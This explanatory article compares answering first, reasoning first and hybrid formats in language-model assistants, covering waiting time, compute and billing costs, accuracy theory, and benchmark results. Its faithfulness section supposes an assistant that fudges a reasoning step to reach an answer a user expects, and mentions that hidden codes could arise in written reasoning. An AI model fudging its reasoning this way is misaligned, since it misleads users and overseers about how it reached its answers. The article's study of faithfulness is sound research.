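# Reasoning before or after the answer in fine-tuned language-model assistants: speed, accuracy and transparency

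## What it means to reason before or after answering

A language-model assistant is a program that replies to a user's message by generating text with a large neural network. It can state the answer and stop (direct answering), write out its working before the answer (pre-answer reasoning), or answer first and then explain (post-answer explanation). A hybrid format alternates between answering and reasoning, or overlaps them.

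An assistant generates text in order, so its answer cannot depend on an explanation written after it. Even if the wording is the same, the explanation's position therefore affects how long the user waits for the answer and how often the answer is right. It also limits what a reader can conclude from the explanation about how the assistant reached the answer.

In research papers, reasoning before the answer is also called chain of thought, explain-then-predict or pre-thinking. Explanation after the answer is also called predict-then-explain, post-thinking or post-rationalization.

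### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, the network takes in the question and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run, called a forward pass, adds one token.

The networks behind these assistants are mostly transformers, in which each token receives a weighted mixture of the contents of other tokens through a mechanism called attention. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes a mask that lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the mask sets the raw attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the network converts scores into weights, so those tokens receive a weight of zero.

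In symbols, with x for the question and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product of one-token steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Now group the tokens into a stretch of reasoning, r, and an answer, y. The two orders become:

Reasoning first: p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Answer first: p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

Sun (2026) describes both orders in essentially this form in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a shorter notation. It writes chain of thought as ε ⊕ y and an explanation after the fact as y ⊕ ε, where ε is the explanation, y is the answer, and ⊕ joins two strings.

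The two products are equal in theory, since both are ways of writing p(r, y | x), the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. A model with perfectly consistent probabilities would produce each pair of reasoning and answer equally often in either order, but real networks are not guaranteed to have such consistency. For direct answers to be as good as reasoned ones, p(y | x) would have to equal the sum of p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) over every possible piece of reasoning r. The network would have to reach that result without writing down any intermediate steps, and for a one-token answer it would have to do so in one forward pass.

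### One question in four formats

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a model gets this question wrong when it answers directly and right when it reasons first. The top two replies in the table are shortened from the paper's examples, and the other two are made up to follow the same pattern.

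| Format | Reply | What the answer can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The answer is 27. | "27": the question only |
| Reasoning first | 23 − 20 = 3. They bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. | Final "9": the question and every written step |
| Answer first | The answer is 27. Lunch used 20 of the 23 apples, and then 6 more arrived. | "27": the question only |
| Hybrid | Probably 27. To check: 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. | "27": the question only. Final "9": the question, the first guess and the check |

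In the reasoning-first reply, each token takes little computation. The 3 needs one subtraction, the 9 needs one addition to a number already written, and the final answer is a copy. In the direct reply, the model has to do all of this before it writes its number.

The answer-first reply is identical to the direct one up to the number 27, so with the same model and prompt, the probability of "27" is the same whatever explanation follows. Asking for an explanation afterwards changes the prompt, and training on explanations changes the model, so either can still change the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this order as a control, and their models did about as well with reasoning after the answer as with no reasoning.

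A later sentence can retract the answer, as the hybrid reply does. The correction is then a new answer with reasoning before it. Similarly, an explanation that came too late to affect one answer in a conversation can still influence the next.

### From e-SNLI to reasoning models

The choice between reasoning first and answering first predates chat assistants. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, credit the distinction to Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*. That dataset adds human-written explanations to 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that holding a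 stick requires using one's hands.

Camburu and colleagues built a system for each order. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier picks the label from an encoding of the two sentences, and the label then becomes the first word given to the part of the network that writes the explanation. In ExplainThenPredict, one network writes an explanation from the sentence pair, and another picks a label from that explanation alone. This second step is p(y | r), which is stricter than the p(y | x, r) of a chain of thought.

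In experiments by Camburu and colleagues, models that explained before answering were less accurate than the model that answered first, but their explanations were better. PredictAndExplain, which answered first, labelled 83.96% of cases correctly, almost the same as the 84.01% for a network that gave no explanations. Two versions of ExplainThenPredict scored 81.59% and 81.71%. When the researchers graded the first 100 test cases by hand, 34.68% of PredictAndExplain's explanations were correct, compared with 49.8% and 64.27% for the two versions of ExplainThenPredict. Order was not the only difference between the models, because the team tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy and ExplainThenPredict for predicting the wording of explanations. The better version of ExplainThenPredict also had an attention mechanism that the others lacked.

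Ambsdorf regards the split design as more faithful by construction, since the second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. But Camburu and colleagues also found that a network given only a human-written explanation could predict the label 96.83% of the time, so the phrasing usually reveals the label. The network that writes the explanation may therefore have in effect determined the label already, with the second network only recovering it from the wording.

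By 2022 large language models could learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. Wei and colleagues put a written solution before the answer in each example, typically using eight examples, and the models imitated the format. They chose the term "chain of thought" partly because solutions and explanations in earlier work typically came after the answer. Unlike the second network in ExplainThenPredict, a model that writes a chain of thought can still read the question when it answers, so it can answer with or without using the reasoning.

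Prompting of this kind helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. Developers can instead fine-tune smaller models, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. An instruction-tuned model, for instance, has been fine-tuned on requests paired with good replies. To teach reasoning, each training example also contains a rationale, the reasoning that accompanies the answer. In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of such training, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the target text as c ⊕ y for pre-thinking and y ⊕ c for post-thinking, where c is the rationale and y is the answer. The training objective is otherwise unchanged. The model learns to give each token of the target a high probability, so it learns the order along with the content. Training a smaller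 student model on text from a larger teacher model is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning removed the need for written rationales. The model generates its own replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* and attributed its reasoning to large-scale training of this kind. DeepSeek-AI (2025) published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers, then its answer between another. The model produced 16 replies to each question, and training compared each reply's reward with the group's average. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to keeping to the format.

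Trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The reward depended only on the answer, not on the content of the reasoning. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the follow-up model, R1, the developers added a reward for staying in one language, which they report slightly lowered performance. They also distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models, which beat the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

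Models trained to write their reasoning in a marked-off section before the answer are called reasoning models, and that section is called the thinking block. Many products hide it from the user or show a summary instead. Chen and colleagues call reasoning before answering the most widely adopted of the training formats they survey.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation can be fluent and persuasive but still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Sun distinguishes plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the answer. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) divide faithfulness into two kinds. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text correctly describes what determined the answer. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the generated reasoning, so changing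 the reasoning can change the answer.

When the answer comes first, its probability p(y | x) does not depend on the reasoning r, so an explanation given afterward cannot be causally faithful to that answer. Siegel and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that such an explanation can still be an accurate description. Reasoning must come before the answer to be causally faithful, but this order does not guarantee faithfulness. The probability p(y | x, r) is conditioned on both the question and the reasoning, and the network may compute the answer from the question alone.

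The apples example shows that either property can occur without the other. Suppose an assistant answers 9 at once, because the network internally subtracted 20 and added 6, and then explains that it did so. The explanation is accurate but had no influence on the answer. Now suppose the user mentions that the teacher expects 27, and the assistant, reasoning first, fudges a step so that the sum comes out at 27. The answer may well depend on that step, so the reasoning is causally faithful, but it is a poor description because it omits the user's remark, which led the assistant to fudge the step.

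Siegel and colleagues would measure the two separately, for two reasons. For some tasks, it may be hard to make a model rely on its written reasoning, and this may get harder as models become able to solve more difficult problems without it. Even when the answer does depend on the text, the words may not have their ordinary meaning, because a model's usage could drift away from human usage or training pressure could produce hidden codes.

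Researchers test whether the answer causally depends on the reasoning by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In forced answer completion, they cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer immediately. If this answer matches the one given after the full reasoning, the remaining text probably did little to produce it. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations, to test whether the answer can be predicted before the reasoning starts.

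### Waiting, accuracy and transparency

Reasoning before the answer and reasoning after it can be compared by how long the user waits and how much computation the reply takes. Time to first token runs from sending the request to the first visible token, and time to answer runs until the complete answer is readable. An assistant that displays its reasoning as it writes, before answering, has a short time to first token but a long time to answer, while a hidden thinking block delays both. Computation is grouped with waiting time here because every token takes a forward pass, whether it comes before or after the answer.

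Accuracy is the share of questions with a correct answer. For a hybrid format, we have to specify which answer counts, because a user who stopped reading the cafeteria reply early would have taken 27 as the answer.

Transparency is how much a user can learn from the displayed text about where the answer came from. It depends on both kinds of faithfulness and on whether the user can see the reasoning.

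## Waiting time and compute cost of each order

The wait for an answer depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes before the answer is complete, so reasoning placed after the answer doesn't add to the wait. Total computation falls only if the model also writes fewer tokens overall, for instance because it stops after the answer.

### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

A server handles a request in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

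Prefill runs about as fast as the chip can do arithmetic, but memory access limits decode because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip uses these parameters only once before fetching them again, which leaves its arithmetic units idle.

A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 GB. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, can read at most 4.8 TB of memory per second, so one pass over the parameters takes at least 3.3 milliseconds. That caps a single user's reply at about 300 tokens per second. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, measured 176 tokens per second for a Llama model of this size on one H200. The first token typically arrived after 26 milliseconds, so reading the whole prompt took about as long as writing five tokens. Prompt reading was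 faster than it would otherwise have been because their server cached the worked examples that many prompts shared.

Servers usually process many users' requests together, so each fetch of the parameters serves several replies. This raises the server's total output, but each user still receives tokens one at a time.

Decode takes more than 99% of the time in reasoning workloads, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). Prefill can take a larger share when a user attaches a long document. In tests reported in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), prefill took longer than decode once the input passed about 2,000 tokens. That threshold depends on the length of the reply, and thousands of reasoning tokens would make it much higher.

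### Time to answer

Let P be the time to process the prompt, including any queue, and let s be the time per generated token. With R reasoning tokens and A answer tokens, the time to answer is:

Reasoning first: P + (R + A) · s

Answer first: P + A · s

This example assumes 800 reasoning tokens, 20 answer tokens, 0.3 seconds to process the prompt and a speed of 50 tokens per second (s = 0.02). The complete answer arrives after 0.3 + 820 × 0.02 = 16.7 seconds if the model reasons first, and after 0.3 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.7 seconds if it answers first. The table also gives times for other moments a user might notice, assuming that an explanation after the answer is also 800 tokens long.

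| Format | First visible token | Answer complete | Reply complete | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 20 |
| Reasoning first, shown | 0.3 s | 16.7 s | 16.7 s | 820 |
| Reasoning first, hidden | 16.3 s | 16.7 s | 16.7 s | 820 |
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | 16.7 s | 820 |

The gap is this wide because the answer is short. If the answer were a 600-token letter, the times would be 28.3 and 12.3 seconds, and the user could start reading while the model was still writing it.

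The formulas treat s as constant, which is a good approximation for ordinary conversations, although s rises when the server is busy or the text gets very long. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, found that generation time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens. They tested Qwen3 models on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient to reach a diagnosis. Accuracy peaked at an average of around 400 reasoning tokens per turn, which added about 4 seconds after every message from the patient.

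In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues calculated the wait by dividing the number of tokens by a fixed speed of 100 tokens per second. These are their results on AgentClinic:

| Model | Direct: wait per turn | Direct: correct | Reasoning first: wait per turn | Reasoning first: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.20 s | 18.2% | 1.55 s | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 s | 35.5% | 2.56 s | 46.7% |
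| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.22 s | 30.3% | 3.25 s | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.17 s | 30.8% | 2.23 s | 37.4% |

Reasoning made each wait 8 to 15 times as long. Wang and colleagues cite research on human conversation that found the gap between speakers is commonly about 0.2 seconds and seldom exceeds 4 seconds. Delay therefore matters a great deal for spoken assistants, many of which overlap reasoning with speech.

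### First token and complete answer

Engineers often measure a server by its time to first token, the time from a request's arrival to the first token, whether or not the user can see it. If the model reasons in a hidden thinking block, the first token is part of that reasoning, so the time to first token can be short even when the user waits a long time for visible text.

Streaming (sending text to the screen as the model generates it) shortens the wait for the first visible text if the product shows the thinking block. In the example, the first visible token arrives after 0.3 seconds instead of 16.3, but the complete answer still takes 16.7 seconds.

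Showing the reasoning can delay the answer slightly. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, recommends leaving out the thinking text when an application doesn't display it, because the answer then starts streaming sooner. The model still generates all of the reasoning, but the server doesn't send it. When a developer asks to see the reasoning, a second model summarizes it, which Anthropic says adds minimal delay.

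In its developer guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also suggests asking the model for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning. This shortens only the wait for the first visible token, unless the preamble already contains the answer. At 50 tokens per second, a 20-token preamble would delay the answer by 0.4 seconds.

### When answering first saves computation

If the model always writes an explanation as long as the reasoning would have been, the order doesn't change the amount of generated text. Both replies in the example are 820 tokens long. The user gets the answer 16 seconds earlier when it comes first, but the server does about the same work.

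The saving comes from not writing the explanation, for example by having the model end its answer with a marker and making the server stop there. Sin and colleagues timed this with prompts that asked for an answer followed by a justification. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the answer typically finished in 0.15 to 0.24 seconds, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.07 to 0.17 seconds when the prompt asked only for the answer. Across their tests, the answer came after about 11 tokens with either prompt. They sent one request at a time to an otherwise idle machine, so a busy service would be slower.

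The other method is to explain only on request. If a share q of users ask for an explanation of n tokens, the expected output per question is:

A + q · n

With A = 20, n = 800 and one user in ten asking, that comes to 20 + 0.1 × 800 = 100 tokens, or about an eighth of the 820 tokens for a reply that always includes the explanation. The formula leaves out the small amount of compute needed to reread the question and answer for each explanation, unless the server has cached them. Users who ask also wait for a second reply. However, n can be much smaller than R, because an explanation can omit the false starts and checks that a reasoning model writes before answering.

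Reasoning before the answer can't be generated only on request, since the answer is supposed to draw on it. A developer can only shorten it, skip it on easy questions, or cut it off once the answer seems settled.

A reply that takes little compute can also lead to a longer conversation. In the AgentClinic tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B needed an average of 9.7 turns when it replied directly and 7.3 when it reasoned first. Converting the waiting times back into tokens gives roughly 210 tokens per consultation for direct replies and 1,870 for reasoning first. The shorter conversation saved the patient some typing but offset only a small part of the extra computation.

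### How long current models reason

OpenAI says in its guide that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At 50 tokens per second, 300 tokens take 6 seconds and 20,000 take almost 7 minutes.

Long reasoning is common on difficult questions. Arif and colleagues analyzed 100,000 samples from Natural Reasoning, a dataset released by Meta, and found that 43% of the responses contained more than 5,000 reasoning tokens, which would take more than 100 seconds to generate at 50 tokens per second. The prompts were short, with 77% between 50 and 150 tokens. The questions call for several steps of reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday chat, for which Arif and colleagues assume replies of about 500 tokens.

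Developers can influence the length of the reasoning through an effort setting. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "xhigh" and suggests "none" for voice, fast information retrieval and classification, though it advises trying "low" first. Anthropic describes a similar scale for Claude. It expects the model to skip thinking on simple tasks at low effort and to think with no limit on depth at maximum effort.

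Some newer models don't let developers switch reasoning off. Anthropic's list of such models includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The reasoning settings on OpenAI's model page for *GPT-6 Astra* start at "low", with no "none" option. If such a model writes a thinking block, asking it to answer first and explain afterwards changes only the order of the visible reply. The hidden reasoning still comes before the answer and adds to the wait.

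### Who pays for hidden reasoning

Providers charge for reasoning that customers never see. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens at the same rate as the rest of the output. In an example from its guide, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for about seven times as many output tokens as appear in the answer. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer can pay for a reply with no visible text. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

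Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, whether the developer sees a summary or nothing. Hiding the thinking block therefore reduces delay but not cost, and the billed token count doesn't match the length of the text the developer receives.

In a post on Google's developer forum, *Do thinkingBudget tokens count toward billed output in Gemini 2.5 Flash?*, a customer quotes Google's price for that older model as $2.50 per million output tokens, including thinking. At that rate, the output for a million questions like the one in the example would cost $50 with direct answers and $2,050 with either reasoning first or an answer that is always followed by an explanation.

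### Memory and later turns

Reasoning also takes up memory while the server works on a reply. The server uses a key-value cache to store intermediate results that attention will need again for every token so far. According to Arif and colleagues, this takes about 328 KB per token for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A reply with 10,000 reasoning tokens would need 3.3 GB. Serving 128 such replies at once would need about 420 GB, about the total memory of three H200 chips, not counting the model itself.

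When the cache is full, the server has to suspend some requests, and it often repeats part of their computation when it resumes them, so one user's long reasoning can delay another user's answer. Arif and colleagues gave a distilled 8-billion-parameter model 10,000 prompts on one H200 and varied how many the server could process at once. When the limit was 10,000, the cache filled almost immediately and the server began suspending requests. Several of the researchers work for Micron, which sells memory chips, but the memory needed per token follows from the model's design and is easy to check. Some designs need much less, including the full DeepSeek-R1's, which compresses the cache.

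An explanation after the answer uses as much memory per token as reasoning before the answer. But if the server suspends the request during the explanation, the user already has the answer.

In a conversation with several turns, the cost also depends on whether the provider keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 describes a conversation in which the visible text carries over from one step to the next but the reasoning does not. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added an option to reuse earlier reasoning. Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from all previous turns by default, and Anthropic bills it as input each time the model reads it. At 800 reasoning tokens per turn, the model would reread 7,200 tokens of old reasoning on the tenth turn and 36,000 over all ten turns. Caching makes this rereading cheaper, but the old reasoning still takes up room in the context window,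 the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

A visible explanation normally stays in the conversation history as part of the reply, while a provider may discard hidden reasoning after each turn. When it does, an assistant that explains every answer afterwards can end up with a longer history over a long dialogue than one that uses hidden reasoning.

### How users react to the wait

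Users can think better of an answer when they wait longer for it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to complete writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant. The first token appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the text then streamed at the same speed for everyone. Participants who waited only 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, although GPT-4o generated all the replies. Many took the delay as a sign of deliberation, but some who had long waits became frustrated or doubted that the system was reliable. The delay made no clear difference to how people used the assistant, but they had to finish their tasks and could not leave.

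People who use chatbots for their own purposes are more likely to leave when they wait longer for a reply. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. They measured the effect of delays caused by congestion at the model providers, which slow a reply without changing its length or the model that produces it. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. They found the same pattern in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

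Visitors to compar:IA did not detectably favor slower replies in their votes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points per doubling of the wait, so the favorable ratings that Tan and colleagues found for longer waits may not carry over to real use. Neither team measured the trade-off that reasoning offers, a longer wait for a possibly better answer.

The way a fast answer appears on the screen also affects how users judge it. Compar:IA sometimes showed a stored reply all at once instead of streaming a new one. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared in a fraction of a second. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

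## Why reasoning before the answer can raise accuracy

Reasoning before the answer helps most on problems where each step depends on the result of the previous step. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass. Once it has written down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result instead of working it out again from the question.

### Layers and written steps

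A transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers, whether the problem is "2 + 2" or a long word problem. Each layer gathers information from earlier tokens and transforms it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, has 28 layers.

Within the stack of layers, results move only upward. If layer 20 computes a value, layers 21 and above can use it, both for the current token and for later ones, but the lower layers can't. A longer prompt therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add steps in sequence. Writing the value down as a token removes this limit, because the new token enters at the first layer on the next pass. In a model with 28 layers, ten written results that each depend on the previous one can use 280 layers in sequence.

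Long multiplication shows why this matters. The product of 47 and 86 is 4042, and a model that answers directly, one digit at a time, has to write the leading 4 first. On paper, that digit comes last:

1. 47 × 80 = 3760
2. 47 × 6 = 282
3. Ones: 0 + 2 = 2
4. Tens: 6 + 8 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1
5. Hundreds: 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
6. Thousands: 3 + 1 = 4

The leading digit of 47 × 86 is 4 instead of 3 only because of a carry that began in the tens column. To answer directly, the model has to do both multiplications and follow the carries before it writes anything. When it writes out the six lines of working first, each line takes only a small calculation. A large model may compute 47 × 86 in one pass, but longer numbers need longer chains of carries, and the model's number of layers stays the same.

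Measurements of models' internal activations fit this account. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes to look for the value of each variable while models solved multi-step arithmetic problems. The probes became more accurate a few tokens before the model wrote the value, which suggests that the model was computing the values while writing its reasoning.

### What the theorems prove

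Several theorems describe what transformers can compute with and without written steps. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly solve arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps.

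*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) analyzes transformers that store each number with a fixed count of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that logic circuits of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones is outside this class.

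With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Intuitively, the model writes the output of one gate at a time, looking up the earlier outputs that feed into that gate. In experiments by Li and colleagues, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) also showed that written steps increase what transformers can express (cited alongside Li and colleagues in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025).

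Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit for chains of lookups, in which the result of one lookup determines the next. A transformer with L layers can't handle a chain of L lookups if:

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per stored value, and n is the length of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that a prompt would need about 10^(10^34.4) tokens for the theorem to guarantee failure. Prompts in ordinary benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of tokens.

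These theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters as the input grows without limit. They don't show that training will find that setting, or at what length a particular assistant will start to fail. When Feng and colleagues trained models on their tasks, direct answers were mostly less than 60% accurate. Even with written steps, the trained models didn't generalize fully. According to *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), models that had learned arithmetic with up to 15 operands could handle only up to 18.

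### Accuracy as the number of steps grows

Kurtulush tested whether the same pattern appears at ordinary prompt lengths. Three instruction-tuned models answered up to 800 questions from each benchmark, once directly and once after reasoning. For most benchmarks, direct replies were limited to 32 tokens, too few to write out the working. Replies with reasoning could run to 2,048 tokens.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: direct / reasoning first | Llama-3.1-8B: direct / reasoning first | Qwen2.5-32B: direct / reasoning first |
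|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 23.1% / 91.1% | 13.8% / 73.6% | 39.9% / 93.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% / 84.3% | 4.7% / 63.3% | 31.9% / 87.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1% / 78.7% | 68.8% / 71.3% | 82.0% / 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice questions) | 90.5% / 90.5% | 82.2% / 85.5% | 94.5% / 95.2% |

The differences within GSM8K are stronger evidence that sequential steps matter, because the questions are otherwise similar. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it solved about 54% of problems that needed one to three calculations, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of those with seven or more. With reasoning first, it solved more than 91% in every group. The group with the most calculations had only 14 problems, but direct accuracy on MATH also fell steadily, from 45.5% to 15.4%, as the number of equations rose.

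Memorized answers don't explain the gap in accuracy. Kurtulush repeated the test with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and reasoning first still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points.

Reasoning also gives the model more forward passes, and Kurtulush's design can't separate this from the benefit of having intermediate results in the text. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two by prompting LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. The dots gave it extra passes but no written intermediate results. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it reasoned first. However, LaMDA had seen this use of dots only in the examples in its prompt, so a model trained to use them might still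 benefit.

Pengmei and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to test whether writing out steps helps a model apply learned facts to new cases. The training data used invented facts, such as where a person works and which city the company is in. Every model was trained on all the individual facts, but the questions that combined them covered only 90% of the entities. One version learned to write only the answer, and the other learned to write the intermediate results first.

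On two-step questions about the remaining entities, the version that wrote its steps scored 100% and the answer-only version scored 0%. Both scored 100% on the entities they had practiced with. When asked to sort three new entities by an attribute, the version that wrote its steps scored 92% and the answer-only version scored 18%.

Writing out the steps failed on a harder task, in which the model had to find the one entity that meets two conditions. The steps were 93% correct, but only 1% of the final answers were correct. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to the amount of work the task requires, since many entities can meet each condition. Written steps are of little use if the model must still do a large search after them to find the answer.

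### Putting the reasoning after the answer

If reasoning helped only because it reminded the model of relevant knowledge, an example with the same reasoning after the answer might help too. Wei and colleagues tested this by moving the reasoning in their worked examples. These are the results for LaMDA:

| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning after | Reasoning before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
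| MAWPS (simpler math problems) | 43.2% | 43.6% | 57.9% |
| Working out dates | 21.5% | 20.9% | 26.8% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 59.5% | 63.0% | 85.8% |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 49.0% | 50.2% | 99.6% |

Reasoning after the answer made little difference on most tasks. It raised accuracy on sports sentences by 3.5 points, but that is about as large as the variation Wei and colleagues saw when they reordered the examples. LaMDA is now an old model, and it got most GSM8K problems wrong in every format.

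In January 2026, Yu, Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B in *Thinking Out of Order*. They wrote 1,000 problems, each with three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and a formula to apply to them. The model had to list the numbers, explain the calculation and give the answer, in that order or in reverse. It solved 91.8% of the problems when the answer came last and 29.4% when the answer came first.

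On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 23% of problems when Yu and colleagues had it answer first and explain afterward. Kurtulush measured 23.1% for the same model with no explanation. Their prompts differed, so the near-exact match is partly luck, but one would expect similar scores if the later explanation contributed nothing to the answer.

### When the order on the page is not the order of computation

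Qwen, like most assistants, is autoregressive, so it generates tokens from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with a reply that is all blanks. At each step it predicts every blank at once, using the text already in place on either side. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks out the rest to predict again. A token near the start of the reply can therefore be among the last the model finalizes.

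Yu and colleagues gave their problems to LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters:

| Model and order of writing | Reasoning at the top | Answer at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, forced to go left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

LLaDA lost 11.7 points when the answer had to come first, while Qwen lost 62.4. The timing suggests that LLaDA lost less because it could settle harder answers later. Each reply took 256 steps, and with the answer at the top, LLaDA settled the answer to a simple sum at about step 10 and the answer to (X + Y) × Z at about step 63, by which time it had usually found the numbers in the passage. When Yu and colleagues made it generate text from left to right, it settled both answers by about step 12. Even then, it did better than Qwen with the answer at the top,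 possibly because it predicts the whole reply at every step, including the explanation below the answer.

This flexibility has limits. For X + Y − Z, finding the numbers and calculating the answer are about equally hard, so LLaDA often settled on an answer too early. On the hardest formula, it delayed the answer until about step 203 but got only one of 109 problems right. Dream, a diffusion model adapted from an autoregressive one, lost far more accuracy than LLaDA on GSM8K when the answer came first. When no order was required, Qwen was still the most accurate model on Yu and colleagues' own problems, so diffusion has an advantage here only if the answer must appear at the top.

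For a diffusion model, then, unlike an autoregressive one, an explanation below the answer may have helped to produce it.

### The car-wash question

In early 2026 a Mastodon user asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of this question 20 times with a prompt that only gave it the role of an adviser, and it never answered correctly. When the prompt also told it to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order, it answered correctly 17 out of 20 times.

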